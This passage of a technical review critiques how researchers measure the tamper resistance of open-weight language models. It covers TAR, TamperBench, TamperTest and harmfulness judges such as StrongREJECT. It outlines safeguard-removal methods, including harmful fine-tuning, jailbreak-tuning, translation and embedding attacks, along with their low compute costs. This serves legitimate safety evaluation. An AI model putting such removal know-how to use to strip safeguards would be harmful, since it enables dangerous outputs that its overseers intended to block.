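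They also found why a different prompt format had exposed knowledge that the first release was supposed to lack. The harmless conversations they had used to preserve the model's general abilities contained a significant amount of the material they were trying to suppress. They cleaned this set of conversations and trained new models by the same method. In the retest, the new biology model no longer gave better answers when the prompt format changed, though Qi and colleagues found it overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

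The abstract of the revised preprint and Tamirisa and colleagues' abstract for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations both give the safeguard's resistance as "hundreds of steps", down from "thousands" in the earlier wording. The figure changed because the tests changed, while the method stayed the same. A reader of the first version would have had little chance of noticing either fault, since the description of the attacks looked thorough.

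The revised tests used 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and hacking. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and the researchers averaged three runs with different seeds. The biology model protected with TAR scored 35 percent on average after the attacks, compared with 61 percent for the best competing method and 70 percent for the model without a safeguard. TAR also substantially reduced the model's general knowledge. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, the model answered 64 percent of harmful requests in a standard set of jailbreak tests, compared with 72 percent for ordinary refusal training.

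Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't refute the revised claim about 500 steps. Che and colleagues, who didn't help build TAR, also found real resistance. The evidence against the original claim is strong, but it doesn't show that TAR is worthless.

Even the revised figure depends on which attacks the developers thought of. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered a two-stage attack that defeated earlier versions of TAR. After that attack, the model scored 59 percent on dangerous biology when they had left the attack out of the simulated attacks, and 30 percent when they had included a short version of it. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, which seems right. But someone who invents an attack the developers have not seen may succeed as the two-stage attack did before the patch.

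### Developers' claims and other people's tests

The history of TAR fits a broader pattern. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. As far as they know, second-party testing, by people who didn't build the safeguard, supports resistance to only several hundred steps, even for methods designed specifically to resist tampering. Dan Hendrycks, who helped supervise TAR, and Peter Henderson, who worked on the retest, both co-wrote the paper, so critics of these defences are not the only people reporting the pattern.

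Part of the gap may come from the units. A run of 500 steps with 64 examples in each batch processes 32,000 examples, so a developer who claims that a safeguard withstands tens of thousands of examples and a tester who removes it in several hundred steps could be describing the same resistance. Units don't explain the gap for TAR or RepNoise. Both claims about TAR were in steps, and the figure fell from as many as 5,000 to about 500. Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise with the same amounts of data that its developers had used.

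Developers can overestimate their own safeguards because they build them against the attacks they know and then test them with similar ones. Casper and colleagues note that several methods, including TAR, train against only a narrow class of tampering. Developers also tend to stop testing once the results are good, while a second party has good reason to continue. The published record may somewhat exaggerate the gap between developers' results and those of outside testers, because researchers who try to break a safeguard and fail have less to publish.

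Filtering the pretraining data might be an exception, since O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to 10,000 steps. But they too were testing their own safeguard. Until a second party runs a long and varied search against a filtered model, the figure deserves some of the caution that the first TAR claim needed.

### Why a removal cost is an upper bound

Let A* be all the attacks that the specified attacker could carry out, including those nobody has yet thought of. The testers' set A is a small part of A*. Extra attacks can lower the minimum but never raise it, so

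$$C^{*}(h) = \min_{a \in A^{*}} c(a)\ \le\ \min_{a \in A} c(a) = C(h)$$

where both minima cover only attacks that reach harmfulness h within the capability limit. C*(h) is the true removal cost and C(h) the one that the developer can publish. If testers remove a safeguard for $27, the true cost is at most $27. For the post-attack score the inequality runs the other way.

The $27 figure holds only for an attacker with the resources in the specification. Someone without the testers' data or skill might have to pay more. If the attack is random, the figure should also cover the expected number of repetitions. These are further reasons to publish the specification next to the cost.

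Failed attacks don't give a lower bound on C*(h). If every attack in A fails within a budget b, then C(h) is greater than b, but C*(h) could still be anything. Readers will take "this model withstood 5,000 steps" to mean that removing the safeguard requires more than 5,000 steps, which nobody has shown. Developers whose attacks all failed should report that they found no successful attack and describe how extensively they searched.

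A larger search can tighten the upper bound. Testers could plot the lowest removal cost found so far against the number of configurations tried. If the cost is still falling when they stop, the published figure is probably well above the true one. If it has stayed flat over many configurations, that is more reassuring, but only for the classes of attack in the search, since more fine-tuning runs don't test pruning. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which configurations are necessary for a good test and which are redundant, so for now testers have no principled way to decide when they have searched enough.

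## Scoring the modified model: harmful answers and retained ability

The formulas for removal cost and the post-attack score both contain H, the model's harmfulness, and U, its general ability. The published figure therefore depends on how testers measure H and U, however well they search for attacks. A safeguard will look easier to remove than it is if the harmfulness test counts empty answers as harmful, or if the ability test is so lenient that attacks count as successes even when they severely damage the model's abilities.

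### Counting refusals and grading answers

The simplest way to measure harmfulness is keyword matching. A program searches each answer for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot help", and counts the request towards the attack success rate if it finds none. This method takes almost no compute, but it also counts irrelevant answers as successes.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight prompt attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack translated each request into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back into English. Its success rate was the highest of the eight under keyword matching, at 96.0 percent, and the lowest when a language model judged how useful the answers were, at 2.7 percent. The researchers read 50 of the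 answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The judge followed the instructions of StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a scoring method, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge decides whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s for specificity and c for convincingness, the score is

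$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but gets the lowest rating for both qualities.

Suppose testers put ten requests to two modified models. Model A never refuses, but its answers are nonsense, and each scores 1 for specificity and 1 for convincingness. Model B refuses five requests and answers the other five in detail, and each of those answers scores 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness.

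| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Attack success rate by keyword matching | 100% | 50% |
| Average StrongREJECT score | 0 | 0.44 |

Model A has lost all of its safeguards and model B has lost half, as measured by attack success rate, but only model B is useful to an attacker.

An average StrongREJECT score can mislead too, because a model with few refusals and poor answers can get the same score as one with more refusals and better answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the score's three parts separately for the models in TamperBench. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base version of Qwen3-8B. The two models refused about equally often, 12 and 10 percent of the time, so the smaller model's lower score mostly reflects vaguer and less convincing answers rather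 than greater resistance to tampering.

### How far to trust the judge

Souly and colleagues tested how well nine automated scoring methods agree with people. They paid five labellers to rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and took the median rating for each answer as the correct score. The table shows five of the nine methods. Bias is the average amount by which a method scored answers too high or too low on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares each method's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

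| Scoring method | Bias | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 grading from 1 to 5 | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned judge | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 grading for their ten-example attack on Llama 2. This method also overstates harm, though they reduced the problem by counting only answers with the worst grade.

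These results favour StrongREJECT, but its developers ran the comparison. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four other automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For one model's answers, a judge called JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. On this measure, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of harmful from harmless answers.

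This is partly because the researchers labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already scored above 0.5, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The paper's figures for how often StrongREJECT was wrong about those answers are also inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the shares as 78 percent harmful and 22 percent harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also notes that fewer answers received higher human ratings of harm. If so, more than three-quarters of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were false alarms.

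All of those answers came from prompt attacks, which often make a model's writing strange. A fine-tuned model can receive the request in plain words and usually replies in ordinary prose, so judges may score tampered models more accurately. The study leaves that question to future work. Until someone tests it, developers should have people check a sample of the answers behind any published score.

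Comparing two scores also requires using the same judge. Hossain and colleagues scored their results twice, once with GPT-4o-mini following StrongREJECT's written instructions and once with the small fine-tuned judge. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.76 with the small judge. Their main results all use GPT-4o-mini.

Changing the set of requests and the grading scheme matters even more. Hossain and colleagues measured how much tampering changed the scores on four harmfulness benchmarks, for 48 combinations of model and attack. StrongREJECT's rank correlation was 0.71 with JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap, and 0.54 with Policy-Eval, which uses the GPT-4 grading in the table. The benchmarks broadly agree, but with a correlation of 0.54, StrongREJECT and Policy-Eval could often disagree about which of two attacks did more damage.

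Testers must also decide how many answers to collect for each request. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, no unaltered request succeeded against Llama 2 by either keyword matching or StrongREJECT's instructions. When they collected 100 answers to each request and counted the request as successful if any answer passed, the success rate rose to 100 percent by keyword matching and 50 percent by StrongREJECT's instructions, still with no attack. Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Testers should therefore state the number of answers per request and use the same number before and after tampering.

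StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so detailed and confident mistakes can score highly. To measure correctness, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. If the original model answers a share U₀ of the questions correctly and the jailbroken model is right in a share U₁ of the cases where it answers, the jailbreak tax is

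$$\frac{U_0-U_1}{U_0}$$

A model that falls from 90 percent correct to 45 percent has a tax of 50 percent, because it has lost half its accuracy. All the attacks got past the refusals, but the tax on mathematics reached 92 percent for some prompt attacks, while other attacks reduced accuracy very little.

### The capability limit

The capability limit guards against a similar loss after tampering. TamperBench sets this limit at 10 percent of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question on subjects from biology to philosophy.

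Qwen3-8B shows why a limit on lost ability is necessary. The original model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly. When Hossain and colleagues ignored ability and chose the fully fine-tuned version with the highest harmfulness score, that version answered 18 percent correctly, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Under the limit, the chosen version had to keep at least 90 percent of the original score, or about 53 percent correct.

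Raising the limit to 20 percent would allow versions of Qwen3-8B that score as low as 47 percent. A higher limit cannot reduce the post-attack score, since every attack that qualified before still qualifies. In TamperBench the scores rose, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A developer could therefore make a model look more resistant by choosing a lower limit, and readers can't compare two scores without knowing the limit used for each.

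Measurement error also affects which attacks qualify. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions to reduce computation. At that sample size, a score of 59 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and an attack qualifies only if the score falls by no more than about 6. Asking both versions of the model the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but chance can still decide whether an attack near the limit counts. Using more questions would make this less likely.

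MMLU-Pro is a better proxy for some abilities than for others. Across the same 48 combinations of model and attack, when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, had no such relationship with MMLU-Pro. A developer worried about biological weapons should therefore test biology separately, because the MMLU-Pro score may not show whether an attack has damaged the model's biology skills.

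Not every attacker cares about the limit either. Someone who wants a model to write abuse may not mind that it can no longer do mathematics. Hossain and colleagues accept that an attack can sometimes succeed without preserving ability. Their limit mainly prevents testers from reporting a model as dangerous when it no longer refuses but can give little useful help.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

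Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 and presented it at the KDD conference that August. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples:

- full fine-tuning;
- LoRA;
- fine-tuning in French;
- three versions of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request has a particular wording.

Two more attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, one with LoRA and one without. The last is an embedding attack, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the numbers the model receives in place of words.

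For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials with different configurations, using earlier results to choose later ones. Hossain and colleagues discarded the trials that exceeded the capability limit and kept the highest harmfulness score among the rest. The program searched only for harmfulness, so some of the 40 trials tested configurations that the limit ruled out. A search for the most harmful model within the limit might have found stronger attacks. The embedding attack was tested in only one configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. Its mild results on models of seven to eight billion parameters are therefore weaker evidence of resistance than the other scores.

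A version of jailbreak-tuning that presents harmful requests as educational was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score across models was 0.84. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so LoRA scored almost as high with less compute. The other three malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

Undefended models with seven to eight billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious attacks, nearly as high as their worst cases of 0.86 to 0.90, so an attacker would hardly need to know which method works best.

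The effect of a developer's own later training differed between families. The finished version of Qwen3-4B was less harmful after malicious attacks than its base version, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.84, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed the same pattern. In the Llama 3 family, the finished versions were more harmful than the base versions, most clearly at one billion parameters. After tampering, the two 8-billion-parameter Llama versions refused equally often, but the finished model gave slightly better answers. It had learned to follow instructions well and kept that skill after tampering.

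Hossain and colleagues also ran shorter, 30-trial searches on two larger models. After LoRA fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86. The corresponding 8-billion-parameter models had scored 0.83 and 0.81. These two models were not protected by their larger size, but they are far smaller than the largest open-weight models, which the benchmark does not cover.

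### Defences under full and weakened attacks

The 21 models include five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack. For a separate test, Hossain and colleagues implemented seven defences themselves and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results after malicious attacks.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
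| CTRL, T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro score of the two Llama models cut from 38–46% to 7–9%; average harmfulness still at least 0.70 |
| TAR | Average harmfulness cut from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two |

TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, looked stronger in the version its developers released. That model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it still refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. But before any attack it scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45 percent. Some of the loss occurred because the model ignored the required answer format. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24 percent.

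The capability limit does not reveal this loss, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one. To count, an attack on the released TAR model had to preserve an MMLU-Pro score of only about 16 percent. A developer who uses such a defence should also report the model's ability before the defence was applied, or readers will mistake general damage for tamper resistance.

Some defences may have done poorly because of how Hossain and colleagues implemented them, mostly with the default settings from the original papers. When they fine-tuned a model on the same kind of data as CTRL but left out CTRL's procedure, its MMLU-Pro score fell just as much, so that procedure may not have caused the drop. They found no protective effect from RSN-Tune, even with its developers' code. All seven defences are meant to preserve refusals, so the results don't apply to filtering dangerous material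 out of the pretraining text.

Because several of these defences were designed to resist weaker attacks, Hossain and colleagues also tested them with LoRA fine-tuning limited to 64 steps and only 2 percent of the training examples harmful. They also searched for better settings for two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR. With Booster, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 for harmfulness after the weaker attack, instead of 0.56 without it, and Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 instead of 0.56. With the simplified TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.22 instead of 0.39. Under the full LoRA attack, every model with either defence still scored at least 0.82.

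So the developer of a Qwen3-8B model with Booster could accurately publish either 0.07 or a figure above 0.8. The low score is useful to a business worried that a few harmful examples have slipped into its training data, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as a measure of resistance to a deliberate attacker.

Hossain and colleagues also dropped a claim about the defences from their final abstract. An earlier abstract said that Triplet, apparently the defence they now call CRL, was often the most robust of those that preserve ability. In the final results, the released CRL model's worst-case score is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. CRL helps most clearly against accidental loss of safeguards, lowering average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

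### The missing cost

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues report post-attack scores but not the GPU-hours or dollar cost of the attacks. They say only that each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples and at most 1,024 steps, and that the embedding attack took several times as much computing.

Those limits allow a rough cost estimate. Given the batch size and maximum text length, the longest run on one processor would cover about 34 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters, or a little over one H100-hour. At $3 an hour, one such run costs about $3.40 and 40 cost about $135. Most trials were shorter, but the estimate excludes the tests run after each one.

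Testers could also use the trials to estimate how many steps it takes to remove a model's safeguards. The trials ranged from 16 to 1,024 steps, so testers could report the shortest one that reached a chosen harmfulness, such as 0.7, within the capability limit. The estimate would be coarse because the search allowed only six lengths, but it could distinguish a model that reaches 0.88 after 16 steps from one that reaches it after 1,024.

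## Whether one summary number can rank models

A post-attack score shows how harmful a model became but not how long its safeguards lasted. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes a score that covers the whole attack, called the tamper resistance integral. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They claim in the abstract that the score allows a "principled comparison" of different models.

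### Safety times capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tune each model for 500 steps, mostly on biology texts. Before they start, and again after every 100 steps, they give the model four multiple-choice tests of 100 questions each. One consists of WMDP's questions on dangerous biology, and the share that the model gets wrong is its safety. The others cover academic subjects, school science and common misconceptions, and the average share that the model gets right is its capability. For an attack of T steps, the score is

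$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot \text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

If t counts steps, this integral can be as large as 500, but the published scores all lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Dahlgren and Muhamed must therefore have divided the integral by T, so the score is the average of safety times capability over the attack.

Two hypothetical models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout. Safety falls from 0.70 to 0.35 in both, but the drop comes during the first 100 steps in one model and during the last 100 in the other.

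| Safety at step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails early | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fails late | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The product of safety and capability is 0.42 before the failure and 0.21 after it, and it averages 0.315 over the 100 steps in which the failure happens. The scores are

$$\text{early: } \frac{0.315 + 4(0.21)}{5} = 0.231 \qquad\quad \text{late: } \frac{4(0.42) + 0.315}{5} = 0.399$$

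Testing only before and after the attack would give identical results for the two models, so the integral captures a difference that those tests miss. But the gap between the scores depends on when the testers stop. If they continued to 1,000 steps and nothing more changed, the scores would be 0.22 and 0.30, and the gap would halve.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each step because a model should have both at once. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for half of the attack, and perfectly capable but completely unsafe for the other half. Its safety and capability would each average 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but integrating the step-by-step product gives 0.

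### The ranking of eleven models

Three of the eleven models are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences. The defences are Latent Adversarial Training (LAT), Representation Rerouting (RR) and TAR. LAT disturbs a model's internal activations during safety training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance.

| Rank | Model | Added defence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
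| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

The paper's text gives TAR's score as 0.161, which would also put it last. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that resistance seems unrelated to size, because Phi-3-Mini, with under four billion parameters, outscores every 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that Phi-3-Mini's largely synthetic training text may have worked somewhat like filtering.

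Each score averages four attacks, each using different training text and a single configuration. As in the first TAR paper, averaging hides the most effective attack and makes a model look more resistant than it is. The attacks are also short. Given the batch size and maximum text length, each processed at most about 8 million tokens, less than 3 percent as many as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

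### What raises and lowers the score

A model that answers four-option questions at random gets, on average, 75 percent of the dangerous biology questions wrong and 25 percent of the other questions right. Its score is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. It would rank just behind Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and ahead of the TAR model, despite having no safeguard and no useful knowledge.

A lack of dangerous biology knowledge is a real safeguard if it survives fine-tuning, and developers use filtering to achieve it. But eight of the eleven models have no added defence, and nobody claims to have removed dangerous biology knowledge from them. Their scores depend mainly on how well they answer biology questions compared with other questions. If a model without any safeguard gets the same share a of the questions right on all four tests, its score is a(1 − a), which peaks at 0.25 when a is 50 percent and falls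 to 0.16 when a is 80 percent. Improving such a model from 50 to 80 percent on every test would therefore lower its score without weakening its safeguards.

Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the leading models stay ahead under all four attacks, and they take this as a sign that the integral measures a property of the model itself. They may be right, but that property could be what the model knew before the attack. If a model has no safeguard against dangerous biology, the attacks have little to remove, so its score would be about the same under each of them.

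The score also counts damage from the attack as a lack of resistance. Suppose an attack on one model leaves its capability at 0.6 and its safety at 0.35, for a product of 0.21. The same attack on a second model reduces it to guessing, for a product of 0.19. The second model scores lower even though the attacker has gained nothing from it. In TamperBench, the attack on the second model wouldn't count as a success, because the loss of capability exceeds the limit. Hossain and colleagues include a defence, SDD, that is meant to make malicious fine-tuning ruin the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed's rule makes sense for a business that wants to adapt a model without breaking it, but it penalises a developer whose defence stops a deliberate attacker by ruining the model.

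The TAR model's scores are also too low to be explained by loss of knowledge. Its average safety of 0.917 means it answered only 8.3 percent of the biology questions correctly, and its average capability was 0.144. Both are well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The most likely explanation, which Dahlgren and Muhamed don't test, is that the scoring program couldn't read many of the answers and marked them wrong. On biology questions, this raises the safety score. Hossain and colleagues found that even before any attack, a released TAR model wrote out the chosen option instead of giving the required letter in 22 percent of its answers on MMLU-Pro. To get 8.3 percent by guessing, a model would have to give unreadable answers to about two-thirds of the questions, so fine-tuning would need to have made the problem much worse.

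Even with perfect measurements, ranking models by one number requires deciding how much weight to give safety relative to capability. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two and let testers raise each to a different power. Suppose one model has safety 0.8 and capability 0.4, and another has safety 0.5 and capability 0.7. With equal powers of 1, the second scores higher, 0.35 to 0.32. If safety is squared, the first scores higher, 0.26 to 0.18. No experiment can determine which weighting is right, so readers need the two measurements as well as their product. Dahlgren and Muhamed do publish separate curves for each model.

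### Differences smaller than the noise

Dahlgren and Muhamed write that the LAT model outperforms the undefended baseline. Its lead is 0.005. The baseline is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but LAT was added to an earlier Llama 3 model, so the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of a newer version of Llama. The ranking omits the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which would have been the proper baseline for all three defended models.

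Small changes to the test also move the scores by more than 0.005. When Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated the attacks on Llama 3.1, the baseline, with a batch size of 4 instead of 8, its score fell by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292. That would rank it below the RR model instead of above it. Dahlgren and Muhamed consider the change small compared with the range of scores, 0.145 to 0.358. That is fair when comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom, but seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 0.022. The baseline score is also slightly uncertain, since it is 0.316 in the ranking and 0.314 in the batch-size test.

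The number of questions also limits precision. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If capability is 0.6, one more wrong answer in biology at every stage of the attack raises the integral by 0.006, which is more than LAT's lead.

Giving every model the same questions reduces the error, because an unusually hard selection affects them all. Some error remains because models differ in which questions they can answer. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 biology questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 points. At a capability of 0.6, that alone changes the integral by 0.027. Testing at six points during the attack doesn't help much, because the questions are the same each time. Some of the temporary recoveries that Dahlgren and Muhamed see in their curves could also be chance.

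Repeating the fine-tuning introduces more variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times on each of two sets of harmless instructions, changing only the random seed between runs. They gave every model the same 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one version of the Llama model complied with 73 percent of the requests and another with 82 percent. Part of that gap came from randomness in the answers, because a single model's results also changed when they repeated the test. Results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so testers who estimate the noise on a released model will probably underestimate it for a tampered one.

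Fraser and colleagues studied small models, harmless data and refusals, so their figures don't translate directly into an error for TamperTest. Dahlgren and Muhamed give no margin of error for their scores and don't report repeating any attack with a new seed. If repeated runs of one model had a standard deviation of 0.02, testers would need about 120 runs of each model to establish a difference of 0.005 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but only two to establish a difference of 0.05. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is expensive but ask reviewers to consider whether running one model five times is worth more than running five models once each.

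### The same defences on two benchmarks

Hossain and colleagues also tested Llama 3 models with LAT, RR and TAR. The table compares TamperTest's scores with the share of harmful requests that the models refused in TamperBench, averaged over the malicious attacks. Higher figures mean more resistance in both columns.

| Model | TamperTest score | Requests refused in TamperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.316 (Llama 3.1) | 10% (Llama 3) |
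| LAT | 0.321 | about 9–13% |
| RR | 0.297 | about 9–13% |
| TAR | 0.145 | 38% |

TAR ranks last in one column and first in the other. It also does well on TamperBench's full harmfulness score, averaging 0.41 after malicious attacks with the small fine-tuned judge, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

These results don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks measure different things. TamperTest's questions measure a model's biology knowledge, whereas TamperBench's requests measure whether it complies. Dahlgren and Muhamed average over four fixed attacks, while Hossain and colleagues search for the most harmful result of each attack. Most importantly, TamperTest multiplies the TAR model's safety by its general ability, which the defence had already greatly reduced, while TamperBench's capability limit doesn't account for that reduction.

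Both teams found that harmful answers were harder to get from the TAR model and that the model was badly damaged. Che and colleagues found the same in their tests of suppressed biology knowledge. A developer could use any of these studies to rank TAR first or last, depending on whether the ranking accounts for the damage.

### When two figures are comparable

Two published figures can support a ranking if they share:

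- the safeguard they concern, such as refusals or missing knowledge, and the formula;
- the attacks, the data, the budget and the amount of searching;
- the harmful requests or test questions, the judge, and the number of answers per request;
- the ability test, the capability limit, and the model from which testers measure the loss.

The developer also has to name the exact files tested, because a score for "Llama 3 with TAR" could refer to either of two versions of the TAR biology model. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) released a second version, which they had retrained on cleaned data, and asked people to use it for evaluations. Dahlgren and Muhamed's configuration file specifies this version.

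The version of the benchmark matters for the same reason. In an earlier version of TamperBench, the model with the Triplet defence had an average harmfulness score 0.25 lower than the undefended Llama after malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues then strengthened the attacks, mainly by using more harmful training data. In the current version, the difference is only 0.06 under the small judge, for what appears to be the same defence. The two versions may have used different judges, which is another reason not to combine their figures.

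Finally, the difference has to be larger than the noise. If repeated runs give the two figures standard errors of e₁ and e₂, the difference should be at least about

$$2\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}$$

If each score has a standard error of 0.02, two models' scores must differ by about 0.06 to be statistically distinguishable. In TamperTest's ranking, that threshold would separate Phi-3-Mini from the bottom five models but not from the four just below it. The RR model, 0.061 behind Phi-3-Mini, is on the borderline.

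Testers can still rank two models after trying more attacks on one than the other, provided that the model they tested less was cheaper to alter and everything else matches. Suppose they try ten attacks on model X, and the cheapest one that removes its safeguards costs $30. They try the same ten and forty more on model Y, and the cheapest success costs $300. Trying the other forty on X could only lower its cost, so X would still be easier to alter under all fifty. If the costs were reversed, the comparison would not show which model is easier to alter, because some of the forty extra attacks might also have worked cheaply on X.

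### When every model fails

If testers can strip the safeguards from every model, a summary score is little help in choosing between them. In TamperBench, the worst-case scores of undefended models with seven to eight billion parameters span only 0.04. Changing the judge moved the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.09, more than twice as much. A customer therefore learns almost nothing from the order of these models, though the resources needed to remove their safeguards might still separate them.

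The summary score is more useful for testing a claim than for ranking models. If a developer announces that a new model withstands fine-tuning, a post-attack score of 0.87 refutes the announcement, even if every other model scores the same. A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one. Later testers may find a successful attack that earlier testers missed, but a high score shows that an attack has already worked, unless the judge made mistakes.

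A uniformly bad result also corrects the assumption that refusals survive release. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the TamperBench researchers, calls the results "sobering" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* and hopes they will push researchers to develop stronger security. The results also give future defences a standard to beat. After 21 failures, a low score for a new model would be surprising enough to justify an expensive second-party test.

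If a developer doesn't claim that its model resists safeguard removal, another score near 0.88 adds little to what readers could have guessed. Testers with a limited budget would learn more by repeating their attacks on the few models whose developers do make that claim.

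## What the model can do once its refusals are gone

Hossain and colleagues removed most of the refusals from every undefended model they tested, and one such attack on an 8-billion-parameter model costs a few dollars of computing. When removal is this cheap for nearly every open-weight model, the danger of releasing one depends mostly on what it can do once its refusals are gone. A developer therefore needs to measure the model's dangerous abilities after tampering as well as the cost of removing its refusals.

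Write K for the score on a test of dangerous ability. With the same symbols as before, the second figure for a budget b is

$$D(b) = \max_{a \in A}\ \{\, K(\theta_a)\ :\ c(a) \le b \,\}$$

The formula resembles the post-attack score but has no capability limit. It doesn't need one if the test is good, because an attack that ruins the model also lowers K and so can't produce the maximum. The budget matters a great deal because a few dollars are enough to bring out the model's existing knowledge, while a few million can also pay for training that adds more.

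### The safety gap

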